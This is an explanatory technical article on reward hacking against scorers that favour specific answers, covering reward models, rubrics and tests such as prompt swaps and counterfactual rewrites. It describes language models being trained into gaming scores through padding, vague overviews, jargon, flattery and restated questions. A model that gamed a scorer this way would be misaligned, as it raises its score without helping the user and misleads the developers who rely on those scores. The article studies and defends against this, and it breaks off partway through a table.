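# How scoring rules that reward specific answers are gamed, and how to prevent it

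## What these scorers are and why they were introduced

In work on language models, a scorer is any procedure that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It may be a model trained on people's preferences, a language model that works through a checklist, or a formula. Models now write far more answers than people could grade, so developers leave most of the grading to scorers. Developers use the scores to rank finished models and to train new ones, adjusting a model until its answers score higher. Many scorers give higher scores to answers specific to the question than to answers that would suit almost any question. This preference is reasonable, but it can also raise the score of an answer that helps nobody.

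The producer is whatever writes the answers, usually a language model in training (technical papers call it the policy). Usefulness is how well an answer serves the person who asked, which the score is meant to measure. Gaming means raising the score without raising usefulness. Most of the literature uses the term "reward hacking", and neither term implies intent. If training has pushed a producer toward long answers because the scorer overrates length, that is gaming, even if the producer has no internal representation of the scorer.

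Usefulness is hard to observe directly, so researchers need a workable test for gaming. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a text's score goes up after changes that add no information relevant to the task, such as appending the same empty sentences to every answer. Across peer review, summarisation and question answering, language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but they were also open to this manipulation. A scorer's agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that it will remain reliable when a producer trains to score well on it.

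### Two meanings of "specific"

The usual definition of "specific" comes from research on Meena, a Google chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether each reply was specific to its context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" fails because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer passes. In everyday English, though, "specific" often means "detailed", which is a separate property. An example is the question "How do I throw a ball?", from *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a later Google chatbot.

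| Answer | Fitted to the question? | Detailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the ball up and then throw it. | Yes | No |
| Practise for twenty minutes on Mondays and Thursdays, and film every third session. | No | Yes |
| Hold the ball in both hands, swing your arm down and up, straighten the elbow and let go. | Yes | Yes |

The first and last answers paraphrase examples in *LaMDA*. The middle one would suit someone learning the violin equally well. *LaMDA* notes that the first answer counts as both sensible and specific but tells the reader almost nothing, so it adds a third label, for interesting replies.

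An earlier paper, *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), varied the two properties separately in a chatbot. One control set how rare its words were, a rough proxy for detail, and another set how closely they related to the other person's last message. At moderate settings the replies were sensible, such as one about Starbucks in response to a question about going for coffee. At the highest relatedness setting, the reply to that question became a list of drinks. At the highest rarity setting, the reply to a remark about studying law was a string of fragments in several languages. In conversations with crowd workers, raising rarity made the chatbot more engaging, but raising relatedness brought no improvement. Word rarity is a crude measure, so this comparison is weak evidence. The failures at the highest settings matter more, because at those settings neither measure tracked anything a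 reader would want.

### The generic-reply problem

Scorers began to reward specificity because chatbots were giving vague replies. In the mid-2010s researchers trained neural networks on millions of messages and replies from Twitter and film subtitles, to give high probability to the reply that actually followed. The resulting chatbots often answered "I don't know", whatever the message. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists one such network's ranked replies to "How old are you?", with "I don't know" at the top and "Twenty-five" well below. On the subtitle data, four stock phrases made up 32 per cent of the network's output, although "I don't know" occurred in only 0.45 per cent of the training sentences.

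The training objective explains most of this. A question about age has many reasonable replies, so the model splits the probability among them. "I don't know" fits this question and nearly every other, so the model gives it a fairly high probability each time, and it is often the single most probable reply.

Li and colleagues proposed choosing replies by their mutual information with the message, that is, by how much the two have to do with each other. Write *S* for the message and *T* for the reply. The score is

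$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

where the first term is the log-probability of the reply given this message, the second is its log-probability whatever the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalise generic replies. At λ = 0 the old rule returns. At λ = 1 the score is the logarithm of a ratio: how many times more likely this message makes this reply. Suppose "I don't know" has probability 0.05 after "How old are you?" and 0.05 overall, while "Twenty-five" has 0.01 after that question and 0.0001 overall. The old rule prefers "I don't know" by five to one. Under the new one "I don't know" scores log 1, which is 0, and "Twenty-five" scores log 100, about 4.6.

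Bayes' theorem turns the same quantity around:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

The second term now measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. Nobody could recover the question from "I don't know", but one could get a fair idea of it from "Twenty-five".

The first version began to choose ungrammatical replies, because subtracting log *p*(*T*) penalises whatever is probable in general, including fluent English. A λ below 1 should in theory prevent this, because the first term then penalises bad grammar more heavily than the second rewards it, but the system found ungrammatical replies that the first term failed to penalise. This was an early, small case of gaming, in which a search for high scores found replies that were scored wrongly. Li and colleagues had noticed that the bad grammar clustered toward the ends of long sentences, so they applied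 the penalty only to the first few words. For the second version, they used the ordinary network to generate a list of candidates, which were mostly grammatical, and then reordered the list using the new term.

On Twitter data, the reordering version more than doubled the variety of word pairs, and overlap with human-written replies rose from 4.31 to 5.22 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences. Human judges preferred its replies to the old system's by a modest margin, but they had been told to favour the more specific reply, so the comparison can't show independently that specific replies are better. A separate rating of overall quality, 3.84 out of 5, covered only the new system. The formula also didn't measure whether replies were true. A chatbot has no age, but one tuned system answered the question about its age with "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long".

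Scoring specificity did address a real problem. To show what happens when a scorer checks only whether a reply makes sense, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers marked 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. They marked none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39 per cent of DialoGPT's, so averaging the two labels put DialoGPT ahead. The workers agreed with one another less often about specificity than about sense (66 per cent against 76), so even human labels for specificity were a little unreliable.

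Developers no longer build chatbots with the 2015 formula. They replaced it with scorers learned from human judgements, first models that predicted labels such as "specific" and then reward models trained on people's preferences. They have since added written checklists.

### How a score changes a producer

The simplest way to use a score is to choose among the producer's answers without changing the producer. In best-of-*n* selection, the producer writes *n* answers to one prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees only the top one. *LaMDA* worked this way. After discarding candidates that looked unsafe, it ranked the rest by three times the predicted probability that a reply was sensible, plus the predicted probabilities that it was specific and that it was interesting. The triple weight on sensibleness gives some protection against on-topic nonsense.

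Selection can only choose among the answers the producer writes. On the subtitle data, the 2015 reordering method gained less than it might have because the candidate lists were dull. A longer list helps with that, but it is also more likely to include an answer that the scorer overrates. If one answer in a hundred contains something that the scorer overrates badly enough to rank that answer first, a list of 16 has about a 15 per cent chance of including such an answer, and a list of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance.

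Scorers can also be used to select training data. The LaMDA team ran their scorers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue, kept the 800,000 that passed, and trained the model further on those.

Reinforcement learning scores the producer's answers and adjusts the producer to make high-scoring answers more probable. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Half the weight of their reward came from a version of the mutual-information score, which they included to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent". The other two parts rewarded replies that were easy to answer and replies that added something new.

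A common algorithm today is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares answers to the same prompt with one another. The producer writes a group of answers, the scorer rates each, and the algorithm converts each score *r* into an advantage:

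$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose the producer writes four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.22 if one divides by the number of answers, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are then about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. The update makes the fourth answer more probable and the other three less probable, and it discourages the first most strongly. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing the probabilities.

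Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the fourth answer receives the same 1.61, because the algorithm doesn't record why the answer scored well. It may have been the only answer that dealt with the question, or it may have been longer or quoted an exact percentage that happened to be false. The update reinforces all of the answer's features, whether or not they were useful. Over thousands of groups, accidental features tend to cancel out because they appear in poor answers as often as in good ones, while the features the scorer consistently favours continue to be reinforced. This is why a small systematic bias in a scorer can do more harm than a large amount of random error.

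Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse in one respect. Scores of 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.48 are nearly tied, yet they produce exactly the same four advantages as before because the gaps have shrunk in proportion. When answers are about equally good, a slight scoring bias toward one style can determine the whole update.

Developers often restrain the process with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the producer's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. To estimate it, they sample answers from the trained producer, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained producer and under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing and large if the producer now regularly writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written. *DeepSeekMath* includes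 such a penalty, but the recipe in *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration. Because the penalty depends only on distance, it penalizes a move toward better answers as much as an equal move toward padded ones. It therefore slows both gaming and real improvement, and usefulness can still rise for a time and then fall while the score keeps climbing.

### Three kinds of scorer in use

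Reward models are the oldest of the scorers now in wide use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model gives a single number to each prompt and answer together. It learns to reward whatever distinguished the preferred answers in its training data, without being told to value specificity. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these distinguishing features can include length and formatting.

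A rubric makes the basis for a score explicit by listing weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model, called the training judge, marks each criterion met or not met. A generic answer meets few of the criteria, so rubrics favor answers fitted to the prompt. Wolfe attributes their spread to the limits of automatic checking, since a program can test code or a numerical answer but not medical advice. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for the commercial systems DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, though companies document the practice only in part. A rubric still only approximates usefulness, and the training judge can misapply it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore check the training judge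 against a reference judge, in their case a panel of three stronger models that takes no part in training.

Information measures score an answer by how much information it shares with some other text, as the 2015 formula did. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses that formula's difference of log-probabilities to justify a method of choosing a model's next word. Newer scorers mostly compare an answer with other answers to the same task, whereas the 2015 formula compared a reply with the message. Xu and colleagues estimate how much information an answer shares with a reference answer. Some versions subtract the answer's agreement with a reference for an unrelated task, which removes the credit for stock phrases. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, a mechanism from game theory in which an answer earns credit for helping another model predict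 what a third one wrote.

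## Testing whether a reward model reads the question

A reward model takes in the prompt and the answer together, but the usual training doesn't guarantee that its score depends on how well the two fit. Both answers in an ordinary training pair are on topic, so a reward model can rank most pairs correctly from length, layout or tone alone. Developers can test for this before they train a producer on the reward model. They change the prompt and keep the answers, or change an answer and keep the prompt, and check whether the score changes when it should.

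### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

Most reward models learn from pairs. For a prompt *x*, a person or a stronger model picks a winning answer, *y*<sub>w</sub>, over a losing one, *y*<sub>l</sub>. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two rewards into the probability of that choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

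The difference in brackets is the reward gap, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a gap of 2 gives 0.13, and a gap of 4 gives 0.02. Anything that widens the gap in the right direction lowers the loss.

The formula includes the prompt, but the model may not need it to fit the training data. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that possible answers vastly outnumber training pairs, so different examples typically contain different answers. The data therefore include few cases where a change of prompt should reverse the ranking of the same two answers. The loss falls equally far whether the model learns that one answer is better for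 this prompt or for any prompt.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, give the standard illustration. If the longer answer wins in 80 per cent of pairs, a model that ignores the prompt and only counts tokens gets 80 per cent of them right. If it always gives the longer answer a reward about 1.4 higher, its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50. Liu and colleagues also prove that ordinary pairs can't always reveal the problem. If length and quality always rise together in the data, no analysis of the data can determine which one people were choosing.

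### The prompt-swap test

Mao and colleagues tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets and compared the reward gap between the answers under the original prompt with the gap under other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so the answer that scored higher under the original prompt usually kept a similar lead even when neither answer addressed the new question. The test covered only one model, on data it had already seen, so it shows that a strong reward model can fail this way but not how common the failure is. Fixed answers that ignore the prompt have also scored well on automatic comparisons.

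Invented numbers for two imaginary reward models show how to read such a test. One answer is "Boil it for six minutes, then put it in cold water." The other is identical except that it says twelve minutes. The table gives each model's reward for the six-minute answer minus its reward for the twelve-minute answer.

| Prompt | Answer that should win | Gap, prompt-blind model | Gap, prompt-sensitive model |
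|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk? (original) | Six minutes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk? | Twelve minutes | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| How do I mend a flat tyre? | Neither | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Neither | 2.9 | −0.5 |

Both models have a training loss of 0.05 on the original pair, and both would rank it correctly on a benchmark. They differ only in the other rows. The second row is the most informative because the correct ranking reverses there. Randomly drawn prompts are mostly like those in the last two rows, where the gap should shrink but need not change sign. A swap test should therefore include some handwritten near-miss prompts as well as prompts shuffled from the dataset.

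A gap that remains after swapping isn't always a fault. If one answer is fluent and the other is garbled, or one says something clearly false, the better answer should score somewhat higher under any prompt. The gap is most worrying when the two answers are about equally well written and differ mainly in which question they suit.

### Measuring the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues turn the test into a measurement by splitting the reward in two:

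$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The first term is the prompt-related reward, which depends on both the question and the answer. The second is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer. Reward gaps split the same way, into a prompt-related gap Δ*r*₁ and a prompt-free gap Δ*r*₂.

Many splits add up to the same total, so they need a rule for choosing one. They require that the preferences implied by *r*₁ carry no information about the model's average preference across prompts, and that the preferences implied by *r*₂ carry none that depends on the prompt. A useless solution still satisfies both requirements: make *r*₁ so large that it always favours the same answer, and let *r*₂ cancel it out. To exclude this, they also make the preferences from *r*₁ as varied as possible. The result is that, averaged over prompts, the prompt-related part should favour neither answer:

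$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here Δ*r*(*x*) is the whole gap under prompt *x*, and Δ*r*₂ is the single number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the average probability one half.

Averaging each answer's reward over the prompts and subtracting can let a single prompt dominate the result. Mao and colleagues give an example in which answer A gets a reward of a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while answer B gets 0 under that prompt and 1 under the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, yet B wins under 999 prompts out of 1,000. Their version prevents this because σ always lies between 0 and 1.

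A binary search can find Δ*r*₂, because the left-hand side falls steadily as Δ*r*₂ rises. For the prompt-sensitive model in the egg example, with the four prompts weighted equally and all rewards between −5 and 5, Δ*r*₂ must lie between −10 and 10. The midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.56, which is too high, so Δ*r*₂ must be above 0. The next two midpoints, 5 and 2.5, give 0.03 and 0.20, which are both too low, so Δ*r*₂ must be below 2.5. A few more halvings lead to about 0.32. So 0.32 of the original gap of 3.0 is prompt-free, and the other 2.68 depends on the question. For the prompt-blind model, the search gives 2.95, so only 0.05 depends on the question.

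The prompt-free gap depends heavily on the weights. In principle, each prompt's weight should be proportional to how likely it is to have produced these two answers. A tester can compute this when the answers came from a model whose probabilities are available. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. If the original prompt has a weight of 0.7 in the egg example, the prompt-sensitive model's prompt-free gap rises from 0.32 to about 2.25, although the model hasn't changed. At a weight of 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. The prompt-free gap is useful for comparing pairs or models under the same weights, but it means little alone, so a tester should also look at the raw gaps.

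### What the split does for training

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they compute it for a sample of pairs, train on those where it is small or negative, and return the rest to the pool for a later step. Each pair can be returned only a limited number of times. They set the cut-off by sorting recent gaps into two clusters. A large gap means the model scores the winner higher for reasons unrelated to the question, so further training on that pair would mostly strengthen the effect of those reasons on the score. If the gap is negative, the model tends to score the loser higher regardless of the question, and training on the pair corrects this.

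They first tried this on data with a known flaw. For half of the examples in a public dataset, they added a copy with the same two answers but the opposite label. The copy's prompt also asked for the shortest or the longest possible answer, whichever made the original loser the right choice. A small reward model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture averaged 46.4 per cent on RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known winners, compared with 52.0 per cent for one trained without the added copies. Training on the mixture with the new selection rule brought the average back up to 51.6 per cent. The model trained on the mixture in the ordinary way had learned to judge answers by length, which was enough to predict the labels on the added copies, and had missed much of what it could have learned from the original pairs.

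For reward models trained on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the rule raised average RewardBench accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent with Llama-3-8B as the base model, and from 66 to 75 per cent with Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues' earlier remedy, which adds mismatched examples to the training data, reached 77 and 70 per cent. In those examples, an answer to the prompt is labelled better than an answer borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed answers are labelled a tie. Mao and colleagues argue that these artificial pairs interfere with the real preferences, a problem their own method avoids by using mismatched prompts only for measurement.

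The improvement partly carries over to producers. When reward models chose the training pairs for a producer, its win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a length-adjusted automatic comparison, was 30.5 per cent with the ordinary reward model, 39.5 with Liu and colleagues' and 40.6 with the new one. Results varied too much between runs to separate the last two. RewardBench is also an indirect test of whether a reward model reads the question, since it compares two answers to the same prompt and never swaps the prompt. Mao and colleagues caution that the additive split may be inaccurate for a given model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

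### Deleting the prompt is a different test

A tester might remove the question altogether. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test and one other on reward models for mathematics, and the results differed sharply. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of eight solutions written by a small language model. Without selection, the language model averaged 24.8 per cent on four test sets.

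| What the reward model received | Average accuracy after selection |
|---|---|
| Solution with its own question | 35.2% |
| Solution alone | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

Deleting the question caused a 3-point drop, while replacing it with a different question eliminated all the benefit of selection. In another part of the study, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores even more than using a different question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

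Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a text is consistent with itself and don't understand the problem. A less pessimistic explanation of the deletion result is that a worked solution usually repeats the figures in the problem, so deleting the question may remove little information. The substitution result shows that these models do respond to the question, at least when it contradicts the solution. They had learned from labels of correct and incorrect work, whereas QRM-Llama3-8B is a general preference model, which may explain why it hardly responded to a swapped question. A score that changes little when the question is deleted therefore doesn't prove that the model would ignore a wrong question.

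### When the score depends on the prompt for the wrong reason

A score can also change with the prompt when it shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by changing only a demographic detail in the prompt, such as the race of the person described. The experimenters kept only answers that the change would leave word for word the same, and scored each with both versions of the prompt. Answers scored higher with the "white" prompt than with the "black" one, by 0.331 when they were sampled under the "white" prompt and by 0.153 when they were sampled under the "black" prompt.

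These figures can be split into a constant of 0.242 in favour of the "white" prompt and a bonus of 0.089 when an answer is scored with the prompt it came from. The constant is larger, but it has no effect in GRPO, which compares answers only within one prompt. The matching bonus matters because it rewards a producer for writing differently to different groups. In an ordinary swap test, that bonus would count as evidence that the reward model reads the question, so a good test set includes swaps that should not change the score.

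A reward model can also pass a swapped-prompt test by favouring answers that share words with the question, without judging whether they answer it. Its scores would still change sharply when the prompt is swapped. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists "overlap bias" among the surface features that can affect a reward model, and measures it as the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the question. A model with this bias would also give a high score to "To boil an egg with a soft yolk, boil the egg until the yolk is soft," which merely restates the question. Adding such an answer to the test set would expose the bias.

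Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested whether reward models prefer answers that fit the question. They made two longer versions of each good answer, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly off it but stayed polite and fluent. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version in 50.0 per cent of pairs, no better than chance. The same model ranked 83.2 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly, so its good benchmark score did not reveal this failure.

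Their remedy revives an idea from the 2015 chatbot formula, which measured how well one could guess the message from the reply. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. The worse the reconstruction, the less the answer reveals about the prompt. A modified Bradley-Terry loss then gives more weight to pairs in which the winner reveals more about the prompt than the loser does, and less to the others. The new reward model preferred the on-topic rewrite in 64.2 per cent of pairs, and its RewardBench accuracy rose to 86.8 per cent. It chose almost evenly between long and short versions of the same answer, whereas the ordinary model's choices had split about three to one.

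A score of 64.2 per cent still leaves more than a third of the pairs wrong. The decoder alone also could not tell human-preferred answers from rejected ones (48.7 per cent), since both were on topic. An answer can fit the question without being good, and Lu and colleagues warn that their signal can favour one that is relevant but false. The signal can also conflict with safety, because a refusal to help with something dangerous contains little about the request and so looks off topic. Accuracy on safety pairs fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent, even though the method switches the signal off in extreme cases.

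*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that holds features such as length and flattery. The method computes the reward from the first part alone, and the paper reports better results after training on both mathematics and dialogue.

### Keeping the prompt and rewriting the answer

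A swap test can't detect a preference for answers that are on topic but empty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for such preferences by holding the question fixed and exaggerating one feature of the answer at a time. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For vagueness, a language model rewrote the answer to mention many aspects of the subject without explaining any.

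A rewrite can accidentally change other things, such as fluency. To account for this, the researchers had the language model rewrite the text a second time to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites so that both texts had been through rewriting. In the vagueness test, the second rewrite covered one aspect in more depth at roughly the same length, so the test compared breadth with depth.

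There were 100 questions for each feature, and three people voted on each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because most of the questions concerned research on language processing. They defined two measures, where Δ*s*<sub>i</sub> is the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the plain one, *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if most people preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise, and the symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't:

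$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the scorer rates the exaggerated version higher. It should match how often people prefer that version, which needn't be half the time. Miscalibration is how often the scorer's choice differs from the human majority's. A scorer can match people's skew exactly and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the exaggerated version in only the first five of ten pairs, and the scorer rates it higher in only the last five, both have a skew of 50 per cent but they disagree on every pair.

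Across four public reward models, miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent, but it was above 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon. Random choices would disagree with people half the time, so the models did worse than chance on these two features. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. The problem was milder for lists, because people liked them too.

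The vagueness result matters most for anyone trying to reward specific answers, because the reward models scored the vague version higher about 61 per cent of the time. One question asked how researchers have studied clarification questions. The first answer described particular neural networks and their training on ambiguous dialogues. The second had headings for objectives, data, methods, evaluation, applications and future directions, with almost nothing under each. People preferred the first answer, but the reward model scored the second higher. The second answer is on topic, so it would do well in a prompt-swap test, and its many headings make it look thorough.

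Relying on the researchers' own votes is a weakness here because they knew what they were looking for, but they agreed with one another on vagueness more often than the crowd workers agreed on any other feature. Large language models used as judges showed the same preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, and found that the models made their largest errors on length and vagueness. The models also chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent of the time. Anyone using a newer model as a judge, including one that marks answers against a rubric, can run the same test on it.

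The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. The reward models amplified these modest preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

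### Training on counterfactual pairs

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. In the new pairs the feature occurs only in losing answers, so it no longer predicts a win. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench accuracy hardly changed.

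| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' preferences had differed most from people's, but for the other three features the intervals include zero. Structure and sycophancy may have got slightly worse because the reward models hadn't overrated them to begin with, so the new pairs pushed them below the human rate. It is therefore better to measure skew against human votes first and correct only the features that need it. Even then, training that corrects one form of a bias can move it elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites from similar instructions, so some of the improvement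 may be specific to GPT-4o's style of vagueness.

Developers who can't retrain a reward model can sometimes alter it while it runs. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies internal features that respond to how an answer is presented and suppresses them during scoring. Across six reward models, this added an average of 7.3 points on the hard cases of RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, without lowering overall performance.

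### A short list of tests

Developers should run these tests on the exact model they plan to use, since closely related models can give different results. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applied five kinds of change to prompts and five stylistic changes to answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B showed statistically significant effects for all five prompt changes but only one stylistic change. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, showed statistically significant effects for all ten changes.

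| Test | Result that counts as failure | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers and substitute an unrelated prompt | The reward gap stays near its old value | The score reflects the answers alone, or one answer is better under any prompt; read a sample to find out which |
| Keep both answers and substitute a similar prompt that reverses the right choice | The ranking doesn't reverse | The model may recognise the topic but misses what the question asks |
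| Change a detail of the prompt that shouldn't matter | The score of an identical answer changes | Training may teach the producer to adapt its answers to that detail |
| Add an answer that only restates the question | It beats a real answer | The score rewards shared words |
| Lengthen an answer on topic and off topic | The off-topic version wins about half the time or more | Fluent padding can earn as much as relevant content |
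| Rewrite a precise answer as a vague overview of the same length | The overview wins more often than it does with people | The score rewards apparent coverage over explanation |

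## Writing separate criteria for each prompt

When a reward model fails one of these tests, its developer can't look up the standard it applied, because the standard exists only as numbers inside the model. A rubric puts the standard into plain text that people can read and change. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to schools, where a rubric tells graders what to look for in an answer.

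Building a rubric scorer takes six steps. A person or a language model writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The developer chooses a training judge to mark answers against the criteria, and a formula to combine the marks. The last two steps, which many published methods leave out, are to attack the rubric by looking for bad answers that score well, and to repair it.

### From marks to a score

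Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks with this formula:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of the available weight that the answer earns.

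As an invented example, suppose a parent asks how to stop a child's nosebleed.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says to keep pinching for at least ten minutes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Says to get medical help if the bleeding continues after that | 2 | No | 0 |
| Avoids telling the child to tilt the head back | 4 | Yes | 4 |

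The answer earns 12 of 14 points, a score of 0.86. The criteria on pinching, continuing to pinch and getting help are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including the advice. The rule about tilting the head is an absence criterion. It works as a penalty, but Gunjal and colleagues phrase penalties positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. If this answer had also recommended tilting the head back, it would have scored 8/14, or 0.57. An answer that said only that nosebleeds are common would still score 4/14, or 0.29, because it doesn't recommend tilting the head back.

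A developer could instead give the fault a weight of −4 and divide by the positive weights alone. The same three answers would then score 0.8, 0.4 and 0. GRPO would train the producer in exactly the same way, although this scoring looks harsher. The two sets of scores differ only by a constant factor and a constant offset, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The choice matters if the developer rounds negative totals up to zero, because bad answers of different quality then get the same score.

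Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, but 0.86 on one prompt may not mean the same as 0.86 on another, because one rubric may be much stricter. *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that rubrics alone also don't give different judges a common scale.

A developer can also skip the formula, show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. The developer doesn't have to tune weights by hand, but can no longer see which criteria affected the score.

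### The evidence that rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks, which can't handle most questions, and reward models, which need many human comparisons and learn accidental preferences. A rubric breaks a vague judgement into small ones that a language model can make more reliably.

To test this, they assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. Language models used reference answers to write the rubrics, which had an average of 7.5 criteria each. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on marks from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher than this comparison model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians,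 and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is not a fully independent test of the method, because it also uses rubrics and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to mark it. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't depend on a rubric.

The reference answers account for some of the gain. A smaller experiment on HealthBench makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| | No rubric | Rubric |
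|---|---|---|
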